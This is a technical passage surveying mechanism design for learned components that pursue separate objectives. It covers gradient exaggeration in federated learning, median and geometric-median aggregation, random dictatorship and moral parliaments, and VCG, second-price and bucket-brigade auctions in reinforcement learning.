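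*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives a formula for the gain from exaggeration in networks without a server, where each party exchanges model parameters only with its neighbours. Suppose *N* parties are estimating the overall mean of their data, and one of them multiplies its gradients by *a*. In the long run, the squared distance between the shared estimate and that party's own mean falls to (*N*/(*a* + *N* − 1))² of what it would be if the party sent its true gradients. With ten parties and a multiplier of 11, it falls to a quarter. The average squared error across all the parties in that example rises by a quarter of the squared distance between the manipulator's mean and the overall mean.

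In this formula a larger multiplier is always better, because the noise in the gradients averages out over a long training run. With limited data this no longer holds, and the incentive can reverse. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration* derives the equilibrium multipliers for a one-round version of the estimation problem in which all parties have data of equal quality. These multipliers are above 1 when the data are good and below 1 when the data are poor, because a party with a very noisy estimate of its own mean does better to rely on the others and on prior knowledge.

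If every party multiplies its gradients by the same number, the exaggerations cancel out, much as they do for A and B, and no party's data gain weight. Tripling all the gradients has the same effect as tripling the size of each training step, and if the steps become too large, training may fail to converge.

These papers propose charging parties for large gradients. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration* has each party pay, at every step, an amount proportional to the squared size of its own gradient minus the average squared size of the others'. A party for which this amount is negative receives money instead, and the payments add up to zero. Doubling a gradient quadruples its contribution to the payment, while the reward from steering the model can grow only at a limited rate. With a suitable constant of proportionality, sending a truthful gradient is close to a party's best choice as long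 as the others are truthful.

The researchers tested the scheme on image classification, sentiment analysis of tweets and prediction of the next character in Shakespeare. Three parties trained each model, and one of them multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor. Without payments, this clearly benefited the manipulating party on the images and on Shakespeare, but barely on the tweets. With large enough payments, it left that party worse off. The researchers chose the multipliers, so the experiments measure the reward for exaggerating and do not test whether a party would learn to do it.

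According to Chen and Wang, earlier payment schemes for federated learning leave a small incentive to manipulate at every step, and the possible gain grows without limit as training continues. In their own scheme, which needs no server, neighbours compare how abruptly each other's parameters have changed over the last three versions, and the one with the larger change pays the other in proportion to the difference. They prove that, for convex losses, the total gain from manipulation stays finite however long training lasts and the model still converges to the correct optimum.

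Both schemes charge for the size of an update, whether or not it is honest. A party with unusual data may send large gradients because the shared model fits its data badly, and it will tend to pay more than its neighbours even if every gradient is truthful. Conversely, as Chen and Wang acknowledge, a party that does not care about the model's quality could keep sending very small gradients and collect payments from everyone else.

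## The view that the rule should ignore how large a report is

Instead of penalizing components for sending large numbers, a designer can use a combination rule under which a larger number has no extra effect. The simplest such rule is the median. If C, D and E report their true targets of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 if E reports 1, or even 1,000 if the range allowed it. A report of 1,000 would move an average by about 333.

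The median can escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem here because C, D and E have preferences of a special kind.

### Medians on a line

Suppose the options lie on a line. A component has single-peaked preferences if it has one best point, its peak, and always prefers the nearer of two points on the same side of that peak. It can rank two points on opposite sides of the peak either way, so a component with its peak at 0.5 may prefer 0.9 to 0.4.

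*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies the rules that are strategyproof for such preferences when each voter reports only its peak. If such a rule is also anonymous, meaning that it treats all voters alike, it must take the median of the *n* reports and *n* + 1 points, called phantom voters, that the designer fixes in advance. If it must be Pareto efficient as well, so that it never picks a point when every voter would prefer some other one, it takes the median with *n* − 1 phantom voters instead.

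With three components, an efficient rule has two phantoms. If the designer puts one at each end of the range, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If both are at the bottom, the output is the smallest report, and if both are at the top, it is the largest. Phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 give the median that Renault and Trannoy found at the equilibrium of averaging. The efficiency condition excludes some useless rules, such as one with four phantoms all at 0.5, which outputs 0.5 whatever the three components report.

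Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that Moulin's results hold for any set of options on a line, including a finite set such as five speed settings. If anonymity is not required, the strategyproof rules that use only the peaks have one parameter for every subset of the voters, so a rule for three components has eight. A designer can use these parameters to give some components more weight than others.

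Overshooting cannot help E. Suppose every other report is fixed. There is an even number of these other numbers, including any phantoms, so they have two middle values, *l* and *u*, with *l* the lower. If E's report is between *l* and *u*, it is the median. If it is below *l*, the median is *l*, and if it is above *u*, the median is *u*. E can therefore set the median anywhere from *l* to *u*, but nowhere else.

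A truthful report always gets E the best of these points. If E's peak is between *l* and *u*, E gets its peak. If the peak is above *u*, E gets *u*, and every other point it could obtain is further below the peak. In the example, *l* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.4, so a truthful E gets 0.4. A higher report changes nothing, and a report below 0.4 makes the result worse. The same argument applies for any *l* and *u*, so a truthful report is optimal for E whatever C and D report.

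For a learned component, this removes the reward for exaggeration without creating a reward for honesty. E earns the same reward from every report above 0.4, so the slope of its reward is zero there, and training neither raises the report nor brings it back to 0.9. Truthful reports earn more than exaggerated ones only if the others' reports vary enough that *u* sometimes exceeds 0.9. Untruthful reports can also form an equilibrium. For example, if C, D and E all report 0.7, none of them can move the median alone.

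The result also depends on each component's preferences having a single peak. Suppose the line represents a steering angle and there is an obstacle straight ahead, at 0.5. A component that learned to avoid obstacles might value 0.1 most, 0.9 almost as much, and 0.5 least. If the other two components report 0.5 and 1, its truthful report of 0.1 makes the median 0.5, and the vehicle hits the obstacle. If the component reports 0.9 instead, the median is 0.9 and the vehicle avoids the obstacle.

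### Medians of vectors

Many components report vectors, such as a speed and a steering angle, or a long list of model parameters. The simplest extension of the median to vectors is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. It is strategyproof if each component's goal is to minimize the Euclidean distance between the output and its target. When the other reports are fixed, a component can move each coordinate of the output within an interval, so the points it can reach form a box. A truthful report brings every coordinate as close to the target as the box allows, which minimizes the distance.

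This argument assumes that a component's preference on one coordinate doesn't depend on the others, which is false for some components. Suppose three components set a vehicle's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A safety component's ideal is 0.2 for each, but its top priority is a gap as large as the speed requires. The other two both report a speed of 0.6, with gaps of 0 and 1. If the safety component reports its ideal truthfully, the output is a speed of 0.6 and a gap of 0.2, which is dangerous. It gets a better result by reporting a gap of 0.6, which becomes the median.

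The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes. For the reports (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is (0, 0). If the designer first rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the median of the same reports is (0.5, 0.5) in the original coordinates.

Components that act together can still gain. Suppose three components have the targets (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If all three report truthfully, the median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from every target. If the first two both report (0.5, 0.5, 0), that point becomes the median. Their distances fall to 0.71, while the third's rises to 1.22.

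There is another problem if these vectors are shares of a budget or probabilities for three classes, because the entries of (0, 0, 0) do not add up to 1. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) discusses a family of rules that solve this problem with moving phantoms. Every coordinate has the same phantoms, which rise together until the medians add up to 1. These rules are strategyproof if a component's loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the output and its target. For the three reports in the example, the rules give each option one third.

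### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the reports. It does not depend on the choice of axes, and it always lies within the region the reports span. Machine-learning researchers use it to protect shared training from malicious participants, because a minority can move it only a limited distance, whereas a single participant can move an average anywhere.

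Each report in effect pulls on the output with the same force, however far away it is, and the output settles where the forces cancel out. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) point out in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* that moving a report straight away from the output does not change the output. A component therefore gains nothing by overshooting in that direction, but it can gain by changing the direction of its pull.

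*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three reports. One is so far to the right that it always pulls the output due right. The three reports pull with equal force, and their pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, so the output must lie on a particular straight line through one of the other two reports. The component that sends the remaining report can choose where on the line the output falls. If it reports truthfully, the direction from the output to its target makes an angle of 60 degrees with the line. A false report can move the output to the point on the line closest to the target, where that angle is 90 degrees. The truthful output is about 1.15 times as far from the target as that point.

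A rule is α-strategyproof if this ratio can never exceed 1 + α. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α, so in general it is not even approximately strategyproof. In their proof, the other reports lie almost on a line, and the points that one component can reach form a very flat ellipsoid. A truthful report can then pull the result to a point on the ellipsoid far from the best one for that component. The gain from misreporting is large only when the component's target is very precisely placed, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect such strong incentives to be rare in practice.

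They do prove an approximate guarantee for large populations. Suppose the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. As their number grows, the probability that any component can improve its outcome by much more than a factor of 1 + α by misreporting goes to zero. α depends on how unevenly the total distance curves around the median. If Λ is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least, α is at least (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and at most Λ − 1. When Λ is 1, α is zero and the rule is asymptotically strategyproof. When Λ is 4, the limit on the gain is a factor between 1.25 and 4. Because the result holds only as the number of reports grows, it may reassure the operator of a platform with a million users but gives no guarantee for an agent with five components.

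El-Mhamdi and colleagues also simulated 500,000 voters with targets drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve, plus 5,000 strategic voters who shared one target. The strategic voters could gain more as the curve was stretched further in one direction. The researchers warn that this incentive can reinforce itself. The best false report tends to lie closer to the main line of disagreement than the true target does, so if many voters misreport, the reports cluster more tightly around that line and the incentive grows. Rescaling the space before taking the geometric median can weaken the incentive, but finding the right scale remains an open problem.

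### The strategyproof rules in Euclidean space

Results from the 1980s and 1990s had already shown that, in a plane, anonymous strategyproof rules are coordinate-wise medians with phantoms, provided that they are continuous or always respect unanimous reports. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, gives a characterization for any finite number of dimensions. Each component has a target and wants the output to be as close to it as possible. The rule involves no chance, and it meets four conditions besides strategyproofness:

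- Anonymity: swapping the components' reports does not change the output.
- Unanimity: if every component reports the same point, that point is the output.
- Translation equivariance: if every report shifts by the same vector, so does the output.
- Bounded individual influence: with the other reports held constant, one component can move the output only within a bounded region.

Jia proves that every such rule uses the same perpendicular axes whatever the reports are. Along each axis, it takes the report at a fixed rank, such as the third smallest, but never the smallest or the largest. With three components, only the middle rank is left, so the rule must be a coordinate-wise median. The designer can still choose the axes and, with more than three components, the ranks.

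In the proof, Jia defines a component's menu as the set of outputs it can reach when the other reports are held constant. Under a strategyproof rule, the output must be the point on the menu closest to the component's report. Unanimity and strategyproofness together imply that the rule is continuous, so Jia does not have to assume it. The rest of the proof shows that the menus must be boxes, all aligned with the same axes.

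Most earlier results for more than two dimensions covered a wider range of preferences, in which two components with the same target could weight the coordinates differently. This helps force a rule to treat the coordinates separately. In Jia's setting, preferences depend only on distance and favour no axes, yet strategyproofness still leads to a coordinate-by-coordinate rule. Jia also proves that no anonymous strategyproof rule has a better worst-case total distance than the coordinate-wise median.

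Other strategyproof rules become possible if a designer drops one of the conditions. Counting one component's report twice breaks anonymity. Taking the smallest report on a line breaks the limit on individual influence, because one component can lower the output without limit. Phantoms at fixed locations generally break translation equivariance, but they matter in practice because many systems restrict reports to a fixed range and have natural reference points such as zero.

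### Choosing an action by its median value

In all these results, a component's goal is to bring the output close to its target. A system that chooses between actions might seem to get the same protection by taking the median of the reported Q-values for each action and choosing the action with the highest median. This is essentially Balinski and Laraki's voting method, majority judgment (*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, 2007), in which voters grade every candidate and the highest median grade wins.

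Suppose components F, G and H value two actions, *a* and *b*, as follows.

| | Action *a* | Action *b* |
|---|---|---|
| F's true values | 5 | 4.9 |
| G's true values | 3 | 5.5 |
| H's true values | 8 | 5.6 |
| Median, all truthful | 5 | 5.5 |
| Median, F reports 8 for *a* | 8 | 5.5 |

With truthful reports, *b* wins. F slightly prefers *a*, and *a* wins if F reports 8 for it instead of 5. Any report above 5.5 would have the same effect.

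The median is strategyproof in grading for each action taken separately. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) defines this to mean that no voter can bring an option's final grade closer to its own opinion by lying. F's false report moves the median for *a* away from F's own estimate, from 5 to 8. F still gains, because its reward depends on which action wins and not on whether the winning number is accurate.

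The median does limit what F can do, because the reports from G and H keep the median for *a* between 3 and 8 whatever F sends. If H's value for *a* were 5.4 instead of 8, F could raise the median only to 5.4, and *b* would still win. If the rule summed the reports instead, F could overcome any difference with a large enough report.

With only two actions, the designer could use a majority vote, which is strategyproof and would choose *a*, since F and H both prefer it. Strategic components would turn the median rule into a majority vote, because the safest report for each is the highest allowed value for its preferred action and the lowest for the other. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule that can choose any of three or more actions must either be a dictatorship or use chance, unless the designer can restrict the components' preferences.

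### Drawing one component at random

Random dictatorship needs no such restriction, as long as the probabilities of the draw do not depend on the reports. A component's report matters only if that component is drawn, and then it settles the decision, so the component should name its true favourite. Exaggeration gains it nothing because the rule ignores magnitudes.

A single draw cannot select the compromise between A and B, and other strategyproof lotteries can do only a little better. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) proves that, with *m* actions, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a probability above 2/*m* to an action that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. This limit is one half with four actions and one fifth with ten.

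The argument for truthfulness also assumes a single decision. Suppose an episode has two steps, and a new draw at each step determines whether component J or component K acts. J wins the first draw and can choose a flexible action or a final one. After the flexible action, the winner of the second draw gets 10 and the other component gets nothing. The final action ends the episode, giving J 6 and K nothing. The flexible action is worth only 5 to J on average, so J chooses the final one, and the expected total falls from 10 to 6. The rule has rewarded J for shutting K out, even though J has not lied.

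This incentive disappears if the system draws once per episode, as Bootstrapped Q-learning does, because the whole episode is then one decision about which component's policy to follow. J would keep control, choose the flexible action and collect 10. But the incentive returns if one episode can affect the next, for instance if a component in control can use up resources that the others will need.

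### Bargaining before the draw

Components that can communicate may do better than the draw. For example, A and B would both gain by agreeing to name the middle action. But if B keeps the agreement and A names left, A gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, so it averages 8 instead of 6. B would also gain by breaking the agreement while A kept it, averaging 7.5 instead of 7. Naming one's favourite is still a dominant strategy, so a promise that nobody enforces gives little assurance.

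A designer can build the agreement into the rule. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, analyse a procedure that adopts a compromise if every voter prefers it to random dictatorship, and otherwise holds the draw. If A withdraws its consent, it now gets the draw, worth 5 to it on average, instead of 6. They prove that, whatever the voters believe about each other, such a procedure gives every voter at least as high an expected value as the draw alone, and sometimes a higher one. This expectation is based on what each voter knows when it votes, so a voter may later regret the compromise, for example if both voters accepted the middle action without realizing they had the same favourite.

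The drawback is that a voter's best report now depends on its beliefs. A component has to estimate what the draw would bring before it can decide whether to consent. If there are several possible compromises, it may also refuse a reasonable one in the hope of a better one. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) tested related lottery methods in simulations with several kinds of voters, including some who adjusted their ballots by trial and error, much as a learned component would. It concludes that these methods would probably lead voters to a compromise in most situations and only occasionally need a random choice.

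### A moral parliament

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use bargaining followed by a random draw to decide how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it. Delegates can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting, and avoid the term "random dictator" because the winning vote may be for a negotiated compromise instead of one delegate's favourite.

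They favour the draw because it gives every delegate some influence. Under a plurality rule, delegates for one theory could ignore the rest if they made up 51 per cent of the parliament. Even a small minority might win a draw, so the majority has a reason to offer it something. A theory's power also depends only on the number of its delegates. If the decision-maker added up values instead, a theory that equated killing an insect with killing a human could dominate every decision, however improbable it was. In the parliament, its delegates gain no extra power by claiming that everything is at stake, though they can still use their votes where they matter most to them by giving way on other motions.

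Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie, because she would enjoy it most. She has 30 per cent confidence in a theory that counts vertebrates but not clams and favours the linguine, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals and favours the curry, and 20 per cent in a rule against eating pork. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it. But the human-welfare theory ranks the curry last, so on this decision alone its 40 delegates would prefer the draw to a guaranteed curry. They would agree to the curry only in return for votes on something else.

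Trading votes in this way requires the parliament to consider several decisions at once. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if it handles each decision separately, it can end up with a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. If it handles all of life's decisions together, this problem disappears, but nobody could work out what it would decide. They recommend a common-sense middle course. A designer choosing between drawing at every step and drawing once for the whole episode faces a similar trade-off.

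A draw can also land on an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates bargain and vote as if a draw would follow, while the decision-maker actually takes the option with the most votes. Since the delegates are imaginary, one can stipulate that they never find out. This would not work for components that are still learning, because their rewards come from the system's actual decisions, and training would adapt their votes to the plurality rule. A designer could train them under the draw and switch to the plurality rule only after training ends.

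When the decision is how to divide something, such as a budget, no draw is necessary. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting charitable donations among the causes that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to one's confidence in each theory. If every component decides how to spend its own share, the overall allocation is a weighted average of the components' choices, so they again have an incentive to exaggerate, as they do under averaging. A component that wants the whole budget split evenly between two causes will put its entire share into whichever one the others have neglected.

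## The view that components should pay for influence

The median and the random draw remove the reward for exaggeration by ignoring how large a report is. They also discard information about how strongly each component prefers one action to another, which made the sum attractive. Payments can keep that information. The system still counts a large report in full, but it charges the component for the report's effect on the decision.

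The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that components may rank the possible outcomes in any order. With payments, an outcome consists of an action and a bill for each component, and the designer knows a good deal about how a component ranks such outcomes. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form:

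utility = value of the chosen action − payment

A component with this utility always prefers a smaller bill, and a bill of 3 always cancels out 3 units of value. The component could never rank "left, with no bill" below "left, with a bill of 5", so the assumption fails.

### What a component pays with

A learned component has no money, so its payments are numbers that the designer keeps track of. The simplest method is to subtract the payment from the component's training reward, and no one has to receive it. If an action brings A a reward of 10 and the payment is 8, the training algorithm updates A as if the reward had been 2.

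The alternative is to give each component a stock of wealth, which grows when the component earns, shrinks when it pays, and limits how much it can bid. A component that keeps paying more than it earns loses its influence even if it never learns to bid differently. Voting budgets similarly give each component a fixed supply of votes to spend.

Neither method guarantees that the components' units match. In an auction, Simpkins and Isbell's wolf component, with its rewards multiplied by ten, would truthfully bid ten times as much as before, and the payment would be small compared with its rewards. Payments can make a component report its own values accurately, but the designer still has to put those values on a common scale.

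### The second-price auction

Suppose the system auctions the right to choose the action. A would choose left and get 10, while B would choose right and leave A with 0, so control is worth 10 to A. By the same reasoning, control is worth 8 to B. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both components bid truthfully, A wins, pays 8 and is left with 2.

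Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy here. Let *v* be what control is worth to a component and *m* the highest bid from the others. A component that wins pays *m* and nets *v* − *m*, whatever its own bid was, so winning is profitable only when *v* is above *m*. A bid of exactly *v* wins in those cases and loses when *v* is below *m*. Overbidding changes the outcome only when *m* lies between *v* and the inflated bid, and then the component pays more than control is worth to it. For example, if control is worth 10 to A, and A bids 15 against B's 12, A wins but nets −2. Underbidding changes the outcome only when *m* lies between the low bid and *v*, and then the component misses a profit.

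This penalty affects a learner's training only if the other bids vary. If B always bids 8, every bid above 8 earns A the same 2, so training does not push a bid of 50 back down to 10. The median has the same flat region. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, training does push A's bid down, but it pushes it below A's true value, because A does best by bidding just above 8. A's best bid then also depends on what B does.

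### Charging for harm to the others

An auction for control also misses the compromise between A and B, because A wins and chooses left.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes the incentive to misreport. Each component reports a value for every action, and the system takes the action with the highest total. In the usual version, each component then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other components' total reported value.

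| | Both truthful | A reports 20 for left |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | Middle | Left |
| A's true value | 6 | 10 |
| A's payment | 1 | 8 |
| A's net result | 5 | 2 |
| B's true value | 7 | 0 |
| B's payment | 4 | 0 |
| B's net result | 3 | 0 |

Without A, the system would choose right and B would get 8. If A reports truthfully, B gets 7, so A pays 1. If A inflates its value for left, B gets nothing and A pays 8. Exaggerating gained A 4 points before payments were introduced, but now it leaves A 3 points worse off than reporting truthfully.

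This works for any number of components. A's net result is its true value for the chosen action, plus the others' reported values for that action, minus the best total the others could have had without A. A's report cannot affect the last term. When A is truthful, the system chooses the action that maximizes the sum of the first two terms, so A cannot do better by sending a different report. Ng and colleagues note that the second-price auction is the special case in which each bidder values only winning.

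Training every component on the total reward from the start would remove the conflict. But many sets of reports lead to the same action, so nothing would then make a particular component's report match its own values. With VCG payments, the reports still show how much each objective has at stake.

The mechanism's guarantee covers only a component acting alone. Suppose two components each value left at 3 and a third values right at 10. Truthful reports select right, by 10 to 6. If the first two both report 20 for left, left wins, and neither pays anything, because left would still have won if either one had been removed. Ng and colleagues describe an alternative, the guaranteed utility mechanism, that resists such collusion. It has components compensate one another, but the designer has to know or learn every component's values to calculate the payments, which removes much of the reason for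 asking components to report them.

Ng and colleagues also trained two agents to bid for five batches of pollution permits under VCG payments. In one version, each agent's reward was the pair's joint profit. Both learned to bid zero for the first batch, and whichever agent won it by lot bid zero again so that the other would win the second. They never communicated, and each saw only how many permits the other held. In a competitive version, where one agent's gain was the other's loss, an agent in one round paid 1.9 million for permits and lost 0.9 million on them, because a lower bid would have let its rival make 4.3 million. Truthful bidding is optimal only for a component whose reward doesn't depend on how well the others do, and rewarding components for beating one another brings back the incentive to overbid.

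### From the bucket brigade to Hayek

Long before this work, researchers used payments for a different problem, crediting the early steps of a long task for a reward that arrives at the end. John Holland's bucket brigade algorithm (1985) trained a population of simple rules, each with a condition and an action. Rules whose conditions matched the current situation bid for the right to act. The winner paid its bid to the rules that had acted just before it, and when a reward arrived, it went to the rule that had just acted. Over many runs, value passed back along the chain to the rules that had acted earliest.

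In Holland's system, a formula set each rule's bid as a fraction of its accumulated strength, with more specific rules bidding more. Jürgen Schmidhuber later let the components determine their own bids and required that no transaction create or destroy credit.

Eric Baum developed the idea into a system called Hayek, after the economist. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum), the market price of using an agent becomes an estimate of the future reward from using it, and the agent with the highest estimate acts next. New agents can enter only if they have higher expected utility than their direct competitors, and the system removes agents that go broke. Baum tested Hayek on Blocks World, a standard planning problem in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999), Hayek solved more complex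 Blocks World problems than any earlier learning algorithm, and learned to solve arbitrary ones efficiently when given intermediate rewards and simple features of the stacks.

*Economy of Minds* adapts Hayek to language models. Its agents all run on the same frozen model and differ only in their prompts. Each has a trigger that determines when it may bid, a policy for acting, a bid and wealth. The Kempner Institute, whose researchers built the system, says they have applied it to mathematics, finance, scientific research, hardware design and the coordination of computing systems.

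In all these systems, the right to act is sold as a single item. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats its author's earlier suggestion that a better market might divide this right into separate goods. That could matter for cases like A and B, where selling complete control to one side excludes the compromise. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has also proposed choosing actions by auction.

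### Selling the next state

None of the early systems had a proof that bidders pursuing their own profit would also maximize the whole system's reward. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) supplied one by replacing Holland's first-price auction with Vickrey's.

They call their components primitives. Each primitive has a bidding policy, which it learns, and a transformation, which is its own fixed way of changing the state. A transformation can be a single move, such as a step to the left, or a whole skill, such as opening a door. At every state, the primitives bid for the right to act. The winner turns the current state into the next one and in effect sells it to the next winner:

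utility of the winner = reward now + γ × (highest bid for the next state) − (second-highest bid for the current state)

Here γ is a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Losing bidders get zero.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the last move of a task earns 0.8. A primitive that can make this move should bid 0.8 to make it. A primitive that brings the system to that point can expect a discounted 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the state it sells, so it should bid 0.72, and the one before it should bid about 0.65. The final reward therefore affects bids all the way back to the first step, although each bid depends only on the primitive's own expected return.

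The proof starts from an observation that Chang and colleagues credit to Baum. The optimal Q-value of a primitive is the total future reward if it acts now and the system then behaves optimally. If every primitive bids its own optimal Q-value, the highest bidder is the one that should act. In a second-price auction, this bid is also the dominant strategy, provided that winning is worth exactly this amount to the primitive.

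A designer could make truthful bidding a dominant strategy by paying each winner its optimal Q-value, but that would require knowing the answer to the problem the system is meant to solve. The market instead supplies the value through the price of the next state, which is correct only if later bidders are truthful. Truthful bidding is therefore a Nash equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy.

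For tasks with a fixed final step, Chang and colleagues prove the stronger result that truthful bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Their proof works backwards from the last step, where truthful bidding is dominant because winning is worth only the immediate reward. If bidders at that step are truthful, the price they pay gives winners at the previous step the correct value, so truthful bidding is dominant there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

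Without that process of elimination, bad equilibria remain. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one primitive and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 to outbid it. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the less valuable primitive keeps control.

### Clones and market bubbles

The utility equation also has a flaw, because the winner pays only the second-highest bid while the previous winner receives a share of the highest. Suppose the right to act in some state is worth 0.8 and the runner-up bids 0.3. The winner pays 0.3 whether it bids 0.8 or 5. But if it bids 5, the primitive that led the system to this state receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and learns to steer towards a state worth far less than that. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

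Their solution is to create at least two primitives, called clones, for every transformation. Clones have identical values, so at the truthful equilibrium the two highest bids are equal, and the winner pays exactly as much as its bid adds to the market. Clones also compete with each other. In most of the experiments, clones shared the weights of their bidding policies, so a policy that learned to bid 100 for something worth 1 would usually face a second bid near 100 and have to pay it. This protection against overbidding is weaker in theory if clones set their bids independently, because one bid of 100 against three bids of 0 would still be an equilibrium. Chang and colleagues also tried independent bidding policies and found little difference in overall performance.

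They first tested the auction on a one-step task in which four primitives earned 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They removed some primitives at random in each round so that every primitive had a chance to win and learn its value. The learned bids came closest to the true values with clones and second-price payments, and were further off with first-price payments or no payment. Without clones, the second-price bids were more spread out, as one would expect when an inflated bid rarely costs anything.

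A second task was a corridor of six states, with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Chang and colleagues compared payment rules that differed in whether buyers paid, and sellers received, the highest or second-highest bid. When sellers received the highest bid and buyers paid the second-highest, bubbles appeared even with clones, and the primitive for moving left outbid the one for moving right. These excessive bids may not have been strategic, since a primitive that bids truthfully for an overpriced state will also bid too much. In the best version, which used clones, buyers paid and sellers received the second-highest bid. Its bids were closest to the optimal Q-values, and it learned the task from the fewest samples. No version without clones found the best route.

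The method also worked on larger tasks. In one, the system chose between trained skills to open a door and reach a goal. When the rewarded goal changed, it adapted much faster than a single policy choosing from the same skills. In another task, it combined rotations and shifts to straighten images of handwritten digits for a classifier, and reached an average return of 0.933 out of 1.

All the reward in these experiments came from a single task. The primitives competed for income, but none had a goal of its own, as the food and wolf components do. The results therefore show that a group of bidders can learn one good policy through payments, but leave open whether payments can restrain components with conflicting aims.

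### Paying for a promise

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), the bidders also share one reward, and they might exaggerate their confidence. The theory concerns an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and cannot work out the consequences of every option. The agent relies on a large set of hypotheses, programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward between 0 and 1.

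The agent holds a first-price auction in every round. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round.

Suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 2 promises 0.9 every time, but its advice earns only 0.4. If we ignore the allowance, it loses 0.5 in each auction it wins, so after three wins its wealth is 0.5. It can now bid only 0.5, and a rival that has enough wealth and accurately promises 0.6 will outbid it. If there is no such rival, it pays 0.5, earns 0.4 and is left with 0.4. From then on it bids 0.4 and earns 0.4, so its bid matches what its advice is worth even though it still promises 0.9.

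The same accounting limits how far the agent as a whole can overestimate its rewards. The agent's estimate in each round is the winning bid. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so its wealth never becomes negative, and anything the winners pay beyond the rewards they earn must come from allowances. The total overestimate therefore cannot exceed the total allowance. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. After 1,000 rounds, the allowances add up to about 12.3, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.012 per round, and this limit approaches zero as the rounds continue.

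The allowances are necessary because a good hypothesis can have bad luck early on. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so one that keeps promising more than the agent expects will eventually have enough wealth to win another test. The agent can keep rejecting that hypothesis only if the hypothesis's losses in those tests grow without limit.

The hypotheses do not learn how to bid, so the first-price auction does not lead them to understate their promises. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a second-price auction would work just as well. Wealth here is a record of past accuracy, and overconfident hypotheses lose influence without having to be corrected. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and they require comparing every promise with the same observed reward. If A and B received different rewards from the same action, the agent would have to decide whose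 reward to pay out.

### Auctions between competing objectives

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) applies payments to components that do have separate aims. Its main example is a robot that delivers food to cats in a shelter. A separate policy pursues each cat, and the designer can add or remove a policy when a request appears or disappears. Every few steps, the policies bid for control, and the highest bidder steers the robot until the next auction, with ties broken at random.

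A policy's control gain is the value it expects if it wins the auction minus the value it expects if it loses. The gain is small if a rival would move in the same direction anyway, and large if losing would mean missing a deadline. To discourage overbidding, Shabadi and Mallik subtract a policy's bid, multiplied by a constant ρ, from its reward. This penalty applies only to the winner under the winner-pays rule and to every policy under the all-pay rule.

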